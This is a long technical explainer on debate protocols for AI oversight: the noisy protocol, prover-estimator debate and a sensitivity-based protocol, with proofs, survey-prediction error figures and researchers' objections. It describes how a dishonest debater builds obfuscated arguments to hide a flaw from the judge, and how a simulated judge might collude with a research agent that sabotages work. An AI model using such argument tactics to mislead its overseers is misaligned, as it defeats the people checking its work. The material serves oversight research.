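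Recent tests have found errors much larger than 0.08 points. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on questions from 20 datasets covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinion surveys and other tasks. In each test case, the model reads a description of a group of people and predicts what share of them chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than giving every option an equal share scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which means its error was about 59% as large as the error from equal shares. Ten models scored below zero.

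Those models are now old, and larger ones scored better, but scores grew only with the logarithm of model size. Giving models more computing time to answer didn't help. Training them to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agree but worsened them where opinion is divided, which is the case the noisy protocol is designed for.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares predictions from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the results of two large surveys, one of American attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. It measures the gap between predicted and real distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. When the models gave one answer for each simulated person, the average divergence on the American questions was between 0.056 and 0.090. When they stated the whole distribution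 directly, it fell to between 0.011 and 0.023. The values survey was harder to predict, with divergences of about 0.037 to 0.046 for the models that gave usable distributions.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng say the best American results essentially match the human distribution. The match may be close enough for market research, but on an evenly split yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to a gap of about 12 percentage points. The protocol prescribes simulating individual answers and counting them, which resembles the less accurate of the two methods they tried, so an honest debater might do better to state a percentage directly.

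Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 Americans and had them predict each person's views on vaccines. In reality, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34%. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree or be neutral, but 26% were neutral. Of the respondents, 43% had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, while the models' predictions ranged from 5% to 28%.

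The table converts some of these results into percentage points.

| Measurement | Error in points | Multiple of the permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, best model, if the true split is 75 to 25 | About 15 | 180 |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng, best average, if opinion is evenly split | About 12 | 150 |
| Huang and Lee, closest model on confidence in oversight | 15 | 180 |
| Huang and Lee, furthest model on confidence in oversight | 38 | 460 |

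These errors are mostly systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same answers every time Huang and Lee repeated a query, so averaging more runs would change little. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which tested models on security surveys, also attributes the gap to systematic differences rather than randomness in the output. The models in *Beyond Averages* (2026) reproduced people's average preferences reasonably well but missed how much people's answers varied.

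Developers had not trained these models to predict survey answers, and debaters could improve by learning from real answers. A simple statistical model that Huang and Lee fitted to real answers matched the overall distributions more closely than any of the three language models did. Training by debate provides some of this feedback, since each challenge reveals how real people answer one question. But confirming that a debater is accurate to 0.08 percentage points on an evenly split question takes about two million human answers. A survey of 340 people on such a question has a standard error of almost three points.

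### Debaters with only an approximate oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming very accurate predictions "may attribute too much power to these systems". They ask whether the theory could work if the debaters had only an approximately correct oracle, O′. They also ask about problems with no written argument short enough for people to check, a difficulty that prover-estimator debate is meant to address.

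An honest A whose O′ is wrong by more than the judge's limit loses when B challenges. The judge could allow larger errors, but a dishonest A could then exploit them at every step. The proof bounds the resulting shift in the acceptance probability by K/d, and the honest side has an advantage only if K/d is less than 1/6, the distance from two thirds to one half. So d must be greater than 6K. If the other limits stay in proportion, a debater's estimates must be accurate to within 1/48, or about two percentage points, when K is 1. The proof allows no larger error even if the judge's sample is perfect, and the errors in the table are at least six times as large.

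The published protocol is therefore most plausible for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, because their answers are easiest to predict. Reducing the accuracy that debaters need is still an open problem. UK AISI also lists this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, where A must estimate probabilities accurately to know which part of the argument to pursue.

### Human input in a safety case

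In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) judge human answers against reality instead of treating them as correct by definition. A safety case gives reasons and evidence for trusting a system in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate, and a model that simulates human judgment decides who wins.

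The safety case assumes that random errors in this judgment average out over training. Developers then have to show that two systematic errors are small: the difference between human judgments and the truth, and the difference between the simulated judge and real people.

As evidence for the first, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on topics such as mathematics, where developers can check the answers. They warn that this evidence could fail because accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to questions that nobody can check, people may have biases that researchers don't know about, and it is unclear how small the error has to be. To reduce the risk, they restrict the agent to technical questions that don't involve value judgments.

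They worry mainly that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human opinion, perhaps in collusion with the agent, and they propose testing whether it is capable of such deception. The survey results suggest this test wouldn't be enough, because a model can be wrong about people by 15 points without any intention to deceive. Developers would also need to compare the judge's verdicts with those of real people, especially on questions where people disagree.

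The safety case allows the agent a small error rate and assumes that each error does as much harm as possible. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes about ten errors, so the argument works if successful sabotage would require many more than ten bad actions, but not if a single one could be catastrophic.

The error rate has to hold for the debates that trained systems produce, and trial debates could underestimate it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

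## Prover-estimator debate: letting the opponent state the probabilities

Even if debaters could predict people perfectly, the noisy protocol would have another limit, because both debaters have to work through every step of the full argument.

The full argument is a tree of claims. The main claim rests on q subclaims, each of these rests on q more, and after d levels the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. If q is 10 and d is 6, the bottom level contains a million claims. Li and colleagues point out that the doubly efficient protocol could settle such a tree with a single human answer, but that its running time would still be of order q^d, which is infeasible in most cases.

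Recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example, follows only one path down the tree, because A splits only the subclaim that B considers false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which A has written a large change to a program and B reviews it. B says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. A traces the function step by step, and B objects to a step that calls a software library. A quotes the library's documentation, and B replies that the program runs with a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version the program uses.

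This is fast, but B has to know at every split which subclaim is false.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know is there but neither can feasibly locate. In the standard example, a fast test shows whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

Let x be the product of two large secret primes, and suppose a dishonest A claims that x is prime. A divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one subclaim is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. B has run the fast primality test and knows that A is lying, but B would have to factor x to find the false subclaim. If B guesses, it picks the right range one time in ten, and A then splits the chosen range into ten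 more. After six splits, the chance that B has picked the right range every time is one in a million.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use the same kind of example but doubt that it would defeat debate in practice, because B might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that B's failure to find the flaw is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Their experiments with human debaters worried them more. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

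The honest arguments were no easier to judge. In one pair of examples, each argument already contained about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To rule for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an answer, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

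They also found a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement P that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "P" and "if P, then F". The second assertion is false if P is true, and the first is false if P is false, so an opponent who doesn't know whether P is true can't tell which one to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion with two more in the same way, and only one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

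An honest B can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest B can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

### Stating doubts instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, B now states how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of saying which one is false, and A has to find a mistake in B's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call A the prover and B the estimator.

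In the factoring example, B can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true. Nine of them are true, so B's estimate for each of those is off by only 10 percentage points. With q subclaims, that error is 1/q.

Suppose A picks a subclaim at random and bets that B's probability is too low. A gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so its average gain is zero. If A splits the chosen range into ten again, B can spread its remaining doubt over the new subclaims, and B's typical error falls to 1/q², or one percentage point. A can profit only by locating the flaw better than chance.

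B has to state a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every possible pattern of true and false subclaims. It would not be enough for B to give each of ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. If the subclaims were independent, B would then be giving A's false conclusion a chance of 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a joint distribution, B can say that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true but that there is no chance that all ten are.

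This protection depends on the two debaters having similar abilities. A reader of the 2025 announcement asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving replied that A and B should be the same or similar models, and that B should be able to see A's reasoning or context. If A is much stronger, it may find arguments that B can't defend against.

### The rules and the rewards

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The corrected version works as follows.

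1. A answers the main question yes or no, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone knows determines the claim's answer from the answers to the subclaims. For example, the claim might be true if most of the subclaims are.
3. B states a joint distribution over the subclaims. This fixes each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its overall chance of being true whatever the others turn out to be.
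4. A names a subclaim whose marginal is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. This subclaim becomes the current claim, and A splits it in the same way.
6. After d splits, a person answers the last subclaim.

B loses whatever A gains. A first receives a small reward that depends on how much probability B gave to A's answer. The other rewards depend on whether B is consistent. Once B has stated a distribution over the subclaims, anyone can calculate the probability it implies for the claim that A has just split. A gains the difference between this probability and B's earlier figure if the change is in the direction A predicted, and loses the difference if it is in the other direction.

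For example, suppose B gave a claim a 60% chance of being true and A said this was too low. A splits the claim into subclaims, and B's probabilities for them imply an 85% chance for the original claim. B has contradicted itself by 25 points in the direction A predicted, so A gains 0.25 times the round's weight. If B's new probabilities had implied 50%, A would have lost 0.1 times the weight. In the last round, the person's answer replaces the implied probability, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0.

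Under these rules, a dishonest B can't easily maintain a false figure. If it switches to accurate figures partway down, A collects a reward for the inconsistency. If it never switches, its last figure is wrong when the person answers. But B could try to move towards the truth gradually, so that it is penalized only a little at each level. To prevent this, the protocol multiplies the weight of the rewards by ρ in every round and requires A to split its claims in a stable way.

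### How far an error can grow in one split

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times e. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated, because B chooses the joint distribution and can pick the one that makes the conclusion most likely to be wrong.

Suppose a claim is true only if all q of its subclaims are. B can assign each subclaim probability e of being false and arrange that no two are false together. The claim is then false with probability q times e, so ρ is q.

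A majority vote is more robust. If all five subclaims are true, at least three answers have to be wrong before the majority changes. The average number of wrong answers is at most 5e, so three or more can be wrong at most 5e/3 of the time, and ρ is 5/3. For any rule that can reach either conclusion, ρ is at least 1, because B can always put a probability of e on one pattern of answers that reverses the conclusion. Li and colleagues later showed that the smallest valid ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already knew.

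Stability resembles the K-Lipschitz condition of the noisy protocol, since both limit how much small errors can change a result. But K limits this effect over the whole computation, while ρ limits it over a single split, so an error can grow by a factor of ρ^d over d levels. K is also defined for an oracle that draws its answers independently. When five people's answers decide a majority vote and everyone agrees on each question, K is only about 1.2 because independent errors seldom affect three answers at once, but ρ is 1.67 because B can make its errors coincide.

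### Why an honest prover does well

Theorem 6.1 in the paper has one part for an honest A and one for a dishonest A. The first part assumes that the problem has a ρ-stable split at every level and that A can answer every subclaim that comes up. Under these assumptions, an honest A has a guaranteed minimum expected payoff, however much computing power B has.

Suppose ρ = 4, there are three splits, and the initial reward is worth at most 1 point. The three consistency checks then have weights 4, 16 and 64, and the final human check has weight 256. Let b0 be the error in B's first figure, and let b1, b2 and b3 be the errors in its marginals for the subclaims that A picks at the three successive splits. An honest A always picks the subclaim with the largest error.

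When A splits the main claim, B's error on each subclaim is at most b1. Stability then limits the error in the implied probability to 4b1. Since B's earlier figure was off by b0, B must have moved towards the truth by at least b0 − 4b1, and this is A's minimum reward before weighting. The same argument applies to the other splits, and at the bottom the human answer exposes the whole of b3. A's total from these rounds is therefore at least

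4(b0 − 4b1) + 16(b1 − 4b2) + 64(b2 − 4b3) + 256b3 = 4b0.

The sum telescopes because each negative term cancels the positive part of the next one, so B's errors at lower levels make no difference to the total. If the weights grew by less than ρ in each round, some negative terms would remain, and B could benefit by letting its errors shrink a little at every level.

The initial reward adds 1 − b0, the probability B assigned to A's correct answer. An honest A therefore expects at least 1 point, whether B starts with the truth or with a lie.

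### Why a dishonest prover does badly

The second part of the theorem doesn't assume stability or that anyone can answer the subclaims. It shows that for any strategy A might use, some B with comparable computing power limits A's average payoff. In the points used above, A earns at most the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small allowance e. If e is 0.05 and A is right on 80% of questions, it earns at most 0.85 points on average, while an honest A would earn at least 1. To match the honest payoff, A has to be right on at least 95% of questions.

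The proof constructs B by online gradient descent, which improves B's probabilities through many small corrections. The method starts by treating every pattern of true and false subclaims as equally likely. It then searches for a test, built from A's strategy, that can distinguish B's probabilities from the truth on average over the questions. If such a test exists, the method shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction the test indicates and searches again. A standard bound shows that no such test remains after a limited number of corrections.

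A's choices of a subclaim and a direction are a test of this kind. If A made a worthwhile profit against B from these choices, the method would have found another correction, so once it has finished, A's bets are hardly better than coin tosses. B may still be wrong on particular questions, and it doesn't need to know where the flaw is, as long as its errors have no pattern that A can exploit.

Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run the method on questions that are too hard to check, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues say. The theorem shows that a good B exists and isn't too large, but developers have to find it by ordinary training.

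The proof also fixes A's strategy first and then constructs a B to suit it. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other adapts to it. A developer would therefore have to keep training B as A changes, and a B that does well against one version of A may do badly against the next. In the doubly efficient protocol, by contrast, an honest B can follow the same strategy against every opponent.

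### The price of precision

To keep e at 0.05, B needs much greater precision than 5%. A small profit in the last round counts 256 times as much as the initial reward. If we rescale the payoffs so that the largest weight is 1, the error that the theorem allows is

η = e / ρ^(d+1) = 0.05 / 256,

or about 0.0002. The computing power that B needs grows with 1/η², which here is about 26 million.

This is close to the 20 million human answers that a challenge requires in the noisy protocol when K is 1. The constants differ, but both figures scale as the inverse square of a precision. In prover-estimator debate, the judge needs at most one human answer per debate, and greater precision requires more computation by B rather than more human answers.

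Each further split multiplies this computation by ρ², or 16 when ρ is 4. The computing bound also contains a factor of 4^q, because B has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q patterns of answers. This factor is about 1,000 for five subclaims and about a trillion for 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as a constant because it doesn't grow with depth, but with a constant this large, the bound guarantees a saving only for very large trees. A trained model might produce suitable probabilities with far less computation.

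The protocol also doesn't reduce computation when A repeatedly splits a transcript into halves. In this case ρ is 2, and a transcript of 1,024 steps needs ten splits. With e = 0.05, 1/η² is about 1.7 billion, whereas an honest debater in the noiseless doubly efficient protocol takes time of order T log T, or about 10,000 steps. Each extra level multiplies the tree's size by q and B's computation by ρ², so B's computation grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is smaller than q.

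Training may bring back some of the human effort that the protocol saves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use A's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, but individual payoffs can be very noisy. If B gives the last subclaim a 90% chance and is right about such subclaims on average, the final check alone has a standard deviation of about 77 points. Measuring A's average payoff to within 1 point then takes about 6,000 debates, and to within 0.05 points more than 2 million, each ending with a human answer.

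### The error in the first version

In the first version of the protocol, B stated conditional probabilities. The protocol drew the answers to the subclaims one at a time, and B gave the probability that each subclaim was true given the answers already drawn. The definition of stability also assumed that all of these conditional probabilities were nearly right.

| | First version, 2025 | Corrected version, 2026 |
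|---|---|---|
| What B states | The chance of each subclaim, given the answers drawn so far | A joint distribution over all the subclaims |
| What A attacks | A conditional probability | A marginal probability |
| Errors from one level to the next | Shrink (ρ below 1) | May grow (ρ of 1 or more) |
| Growth of the rewards per round | 4/(e(1 − ρ)), which is 160 for e = 0.05 and ρ = 1/2 | ρ |

The proof for an honest A originally contained a mistake, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the corrected version. A looked for the largest error among the probabilities B stated along the sequence of answers actually drawn. The proof relied on the claim that if these errors were all small, B's conditional probabilities were nearly right after every possible sequence. That claim is false because B could have put its errors in sequences that are rarely drawn.

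Suppose that five subclaims are all true and the majority decides. B gives a 90% chance that all five are true and a 10% chance that three of them, chosen at random, are false. B's probability for the first subclaim is therefore 94%, which is 6 points too low. If the first answer comes out as true, the error in the next probability is about 3 points, and it keeps shrinking as more true answers follow. Nine times in ten, all five answers come out as true, and in those cases A never sees an error of more than 6 points.

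But if the first answer comes out false, B gives the second subclaim only a 50% chance. B's mistakes are concentrated on this rare branch. If B's conditional probabilities were off by no more than 6 points on every branch, the majority would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. With the concentrated errors, it is wrong 10% of the time. Under the first version, this majority vote would have counted as very stable, and B's view of the main claim as almost exactly right.

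Marginal probabilities include the rare branches. B's distribution gives each of the five subclaims a 6% chance of being false, whatever order they are drawn in, and a ρ of 5/3 correctly limits the error in the conclusion to 10%.

The correction changed what stability means. In the first version, errors shrank from one level to the next, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set ρ to 1/2. With marginals, ρ can't be below 1, so a debate has to allow for errors that grow on the way up the tree, but the rewards can grow much more slowly. For three splits, the first version's factor of 160 would have made the final human check worth more than 600 million times the initial reward.

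### People who disagree

The oracle's answers in prover-estimator debate are fixed, so every subclaim is either true or false. A probability of 75% from B expresses its uncertainty about which it is, whereas in the noisy protocol the same figure means that three quarters of people would say yes.

The last step would still work if a randomly chosen person's answer replaced the fixed one. If 75% of people say yes and B states 60%, A gains 0.15 on average by betting that the figure is too low. One person per debate would be enough, because the noise averages out over many debates.

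The splits cause more trouble. Suppose a claim is true only if two subclaims both are, and people are evenly divided on each. If the judge asks a different person about each subclaim, both answers are yes 25% of the time. But B can state a distribution in which both subclaims are true half the time and both are false otherwise. Its marginals are correct, at 50% each, but it gives the conclusion a probability of 50% instead of 25%. A has no wrong marginal to challenge. This can't happen when every subclaim has a fixed answer, because marginals close to 0 or 1 nearly determine the joint distribution. Extending the protocol to people who disagree would therefore also require a way to check correlations.

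### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate on language models, using multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the debaters for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round so that the estimator could adapt to the prover.

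Guan and Hou report that the debaters did not learn to argue truthfully, and instead either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the models' small size isn't the only reason.

The experiment is a weak test of the theory. The estimator was trained to match the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims and scored by the squared error of its probabilities, while the theorem is about the consistency rewards. Such verdicts would also be unavailable for the hard subclaims that make an argument obfuscated. A model with a billion parameters may be too weak to split a claim sensibly. The result does support the concern that training may be unable to find a good estimator even when one exists.

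### Barnes's objections

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described obfuscated arguments, replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

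Her main point was that the hard part had always been stopping dishonest arguments without also rejecting honest ones that are long and fragile. A judge can stop the dishonest ones simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had given. An honest debater would still lose with a correct argument in which every step has to hold.

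Barnes also considered the stability condition strong. She read the first version as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof. She said that stability and compactness matter in combination, because a small argument can tolerate more fragility than a large one. The deciding factor is how fast the judge gets evidence about which debater is dishonest.

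The corrected version partly meets this objection. It admits arguments in which errors add up, as long as ρ^d does not grow too large for A to handle. A proof that A splits into a few steps, each with a few parts, may now qualify, but a long proof still makes ρ^d too large. The trade-off that Barnes described appears in ρ^d, which depends on both the fragility of the splits and the depth of the tree.

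Irving agreed with Barnes's general assessment. He said that researchers needed more experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and requiring very reliable verdicts instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. Irving also added a third requirement to her two, that A must know the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise, A could use an algebraic trick to restate any problem so that it had plenty of independent evidence that nobody could evaluate.

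Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, questioned why the result shouldn't count as a substantial advance if the problem now affected only honest arguments. He saw the cost of training by debate as the practical question. To test whether stable arguments exist, he proposed using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not, so the debaters would have to argue about which proof is most natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

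Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer only one general method for making a fragile argument stable, which is to use independent evidence. A replaces each human answer with the majority of many separate pieces of evidence, and repeats this at every level of the tree. The amount of evidence grows exponentially with depth, so with 25 copies per level, three levels need 15,625 pieces for each original answer. The majority is reliable only if the pieces are independent. If they share a mistake, the argument can be stable and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the protocol doesn't check for this. A failure of independence can therefore threaten safety as well as usefulness, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could recognise such a failure.

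## Testing how sensitive an argument is to small errors

In prover-estimator debate, B has to learn probabilities that A can't exploit, and may have to relearn them whenever A changes its strategy. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which B examines the structure of A's argument instead of estimating probabilities. B rejects the argument if small errors could too easily overturn it, and otherwise picks a part of it at random to check.

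The protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee covers every individual question instead of an average over many. In the July 2026 correction to their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Four of that paper's six authors, including the three who found the original error, then wrote the new paper.

### The rules

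Everyone agrees in advance on a rule that determines a claim's answer from the answers to its subclaims. A states its answer to the main question. The debate then goes through d levels, where d is the depth of the recursion and not the precision parameter of the noisy protocol. At each level:

1. A splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If these answers don't imply the answer A has already given for the claim, A loses.
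2. B calculates the split's fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily wrong answers could reverse the conclusion. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, A loses.
3. Otherwise, B picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

At the bottom, a person answers the last subclaim, and A wins if its own answer was the same.

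B can't win by falsely calling a split too sensitive, because a computer can check the objection using only the agreed rule and A's stated answers, without human judgment. People still have to be able to confirm that the subclaims settle the claim. Li and colleagues require this check to be easy and don't count it among the human answers.

### Sensitive blocks

Suppose a claim is true if a key experiment is sound and at least two of its three replications are sound. A says that all four studies are sound. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing A's answers would reverse the conclusion. The subclaim about the key experiment is a sensitive block by itself, and the subclaims about any two replications also form one.

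Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Each sensitive block S gets a weight w_S of zero or more, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest possible sum of all the weights:

maximise Σ_S w_S, subject to Σ_(S containing i) w_S ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

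In the example, the best choice gives a weight of 1 to the key experiment and 1/2 to each of the three pairs. Each replication belongs to two pairs, so it reaches its limit of 1. The weights sum to 2.5.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here gives a weight t_i of zero or more to each subclaim instead of each block:

minimise Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_(i in S) t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block S.

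A weight of 1 for the key experiment and 1/2 for each replication meets this condition, and the sum is again 2.5.

B divides each of these weights by their sum, so it picks the key experiment 40% of the time and each replication 20% of the time. If A's conclusion is false, the subclaims that A answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would give the right conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so B picks one of them with probability at least 1/2.5, or 40%. If B gave all four studies an equal chance, it would find a lie about the key experiment only 25% of the time.

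Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, attribute the measure to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals an older measure of how many inputs a randomised checker must read to verify their claimed values. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) describes a checker that reads each input with probability equal to its dual weight. In the example, it would always check the key experiment and would check each replication half the time. In a debate, B can choose only one subclaim to follow at each level.

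### Checking a body of literature

Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with an AI agent that does social science research. The agent, A, claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the correct, published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim concerns one paper.

Suppose A says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If the conclusion is false, A must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of the papers A counted, so B finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4 by picking one of those counted papers at random, and the sensitivity is 4.

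With the 50 to 49 majority mentioned earlier, a random check finds a single false subclaim one time in 50, and B might have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. The table shows how the sensitivity depends on the size of the majority that A claims.

| Papers out of 99 that A says agree | Wrong answers needed to reverse the majority | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
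| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

The last column matters when the debate has three levels. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, the bottom level contains 99³ = 970,299 subclaims. With ρ = 4, B reaches a false one with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, even if B knows nothing about the papers.

The sensitivity also depends on which answer A defends. If A says that every step of a 1,000-step proof is valid, the sensitivity is 1,000. If A says that the proof fails at step 412, the sensitivity is 1, because the conclusion depends only on A's answer about that step, which B checks. A long proof is therefore harder to defend than to refute, provided that A can find the invalid step.

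With ρ = 4, the protocol rejects the obfuscated factoring argument because its split into ten ranges has a sensitivity of 10. A loses immediately, and B doesn't have to find the factor. But an honest A that uses the same split to argue that a prime number is prime also loses, so Barnes's objection about correct but fragile arguments still applies.

### What the guarantees cover

An honest A wins every time if it can split each claim within the limit ρ and answer all the subclaims correctly. With three levels and 99 subclaims per level, it has to answer 297 subclaims in one debate. In a debate with d levels, a dishonest A loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever its strategy, because B finds a false subclaim at each level with probability at least 1/ρ.

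Winning one debate is weak evidence that A's answer is true, since with ρ = 4 and three levels a dishonest A may win 63 times in 64. But an honest A never loses, so a single loss in a series of debates shows that the answer is false. In this example, 293 debates give a 99% chance of exposing a false answer. In general, with on the order of ρ^d log n debates, where n is the length of the question, the chance of missing a false answer shrinks as a power of 1/n.

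Developers can choose the limit ρ. A higher limit admits more fragile arguments, but B then needs more debates to expose a lie. When the depth grows with the logarithm of n, as is standard in this theory, exposing a lie takes less work than checking the whole tree by a polynomial factor. With 99 subclaims per split and ρ = 4, the work is roughly the tree's size to the power 0.3.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In a single debate, this is not quite true of B, because a B that knew which paper A lied about would do better to pick that paper than to choose at random. After enough repetitions, though, random choice wins with probability close to 1, so knowing more would barely help. The honest B also follows the same rule against every A, unlike in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues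 argue that training is much more stable when honesty is dominant.

The signal for training is still weak, since a dishonest A may lose so few debates.

B's calculation can also be large, because splitting a claim into 20 subclaims can produce up to about a million sensitive blocks, and each block adds a constraint to the linear program. For symmetric rules such as a majority vote, B can use a short formula instead.

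An ordinary computer program could play B, since B only solves a linear program and draws random numbers, but a capable AI system could save human effort in this role. In the published protocol, a person answers a question at the end of every debate, which means 293 human answers in the example. If B can predict people's answers, it could follow many paths, compare its predictions with A's answers, and call on the judge only where it expects a person to contradict A. One human answer would then be enough, with B's predictions replacing the rest.

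### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that, in their model, finding a false subclaim takes on the order of ρ^d questions to the oracle. This holds even when the judge and an honest B work together, see the whole tree of subclaims at once, and choose each question after seeing the previous answers.

In one split, 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, and a checker asks about a single paper. If we pick 17 of the 66 at random, the checker asks about one of those 17 at most 26% of the time on average, because 17 is 26% of 66. So there is some particular group of 17 that it asks about no more often than that. If these 17 papers didn't support the assumption and everything else stayed the same, the right answer would be the opposite, but the checker could detect the change only by asking about one of them.

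For other combining rules, the block weights w_S determine how to pick the group at random. With more levels, the proof uses a rarely checked group at the top and another below each of its members, and the probabilities multiply. In the example, three levels reduce the probability from 26% to 1.7%. A checker that asks m questions is at most m times as likely to notice the change as one that asks a single question.

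In general, if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a second oracle that reverses the right answer but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. If the checker is right 99% of the time with either oracle, its probability of accepting must differ by at least 98 percentage points between them. So when ρ^d is 64, the checker must ask at least 63 questions.

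The bound is instance-wise, meaning it applies to each tree and not just the hardest one. It assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. If all 99 subclaims led to the same question, one answer would settle them. The bound also doesn't rule out that A could find another way to split the claim that has a lower sensitivity.

*Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* already contained the theory of how such measures multiply from level to level. Standard methods for proving lower bounds on random checking also lead to fractional block sensitivity. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent* (Kokainis, Prūsis and colleagues, 2017) shows that all known methods in one major family give exactly this measure for any function defined on all inputs.

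The bound counts B's questions as well as the judge's, so it limits total checking rather than human work. It therefore doesn't conflict with the doubly efficient protocol, where the judge asks one person but B may have to examine the entire tree.

Most importantly, the proof treats human judgment as a black box. In the imaginary world, people's views change on 17 papers and stay the same on everything else. If judgments on similar papers are related, such a change might be impossible, and a checker could learn about many papers by asking about a few. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as the strongest single-machine proofs require, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. They also suggest that B might exploit the limits on A's computing power.

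Another way to avoid the bound is to treat fragile subclaims separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate only for judgments that rest on noisy evidence.

### Proofs with a single machine

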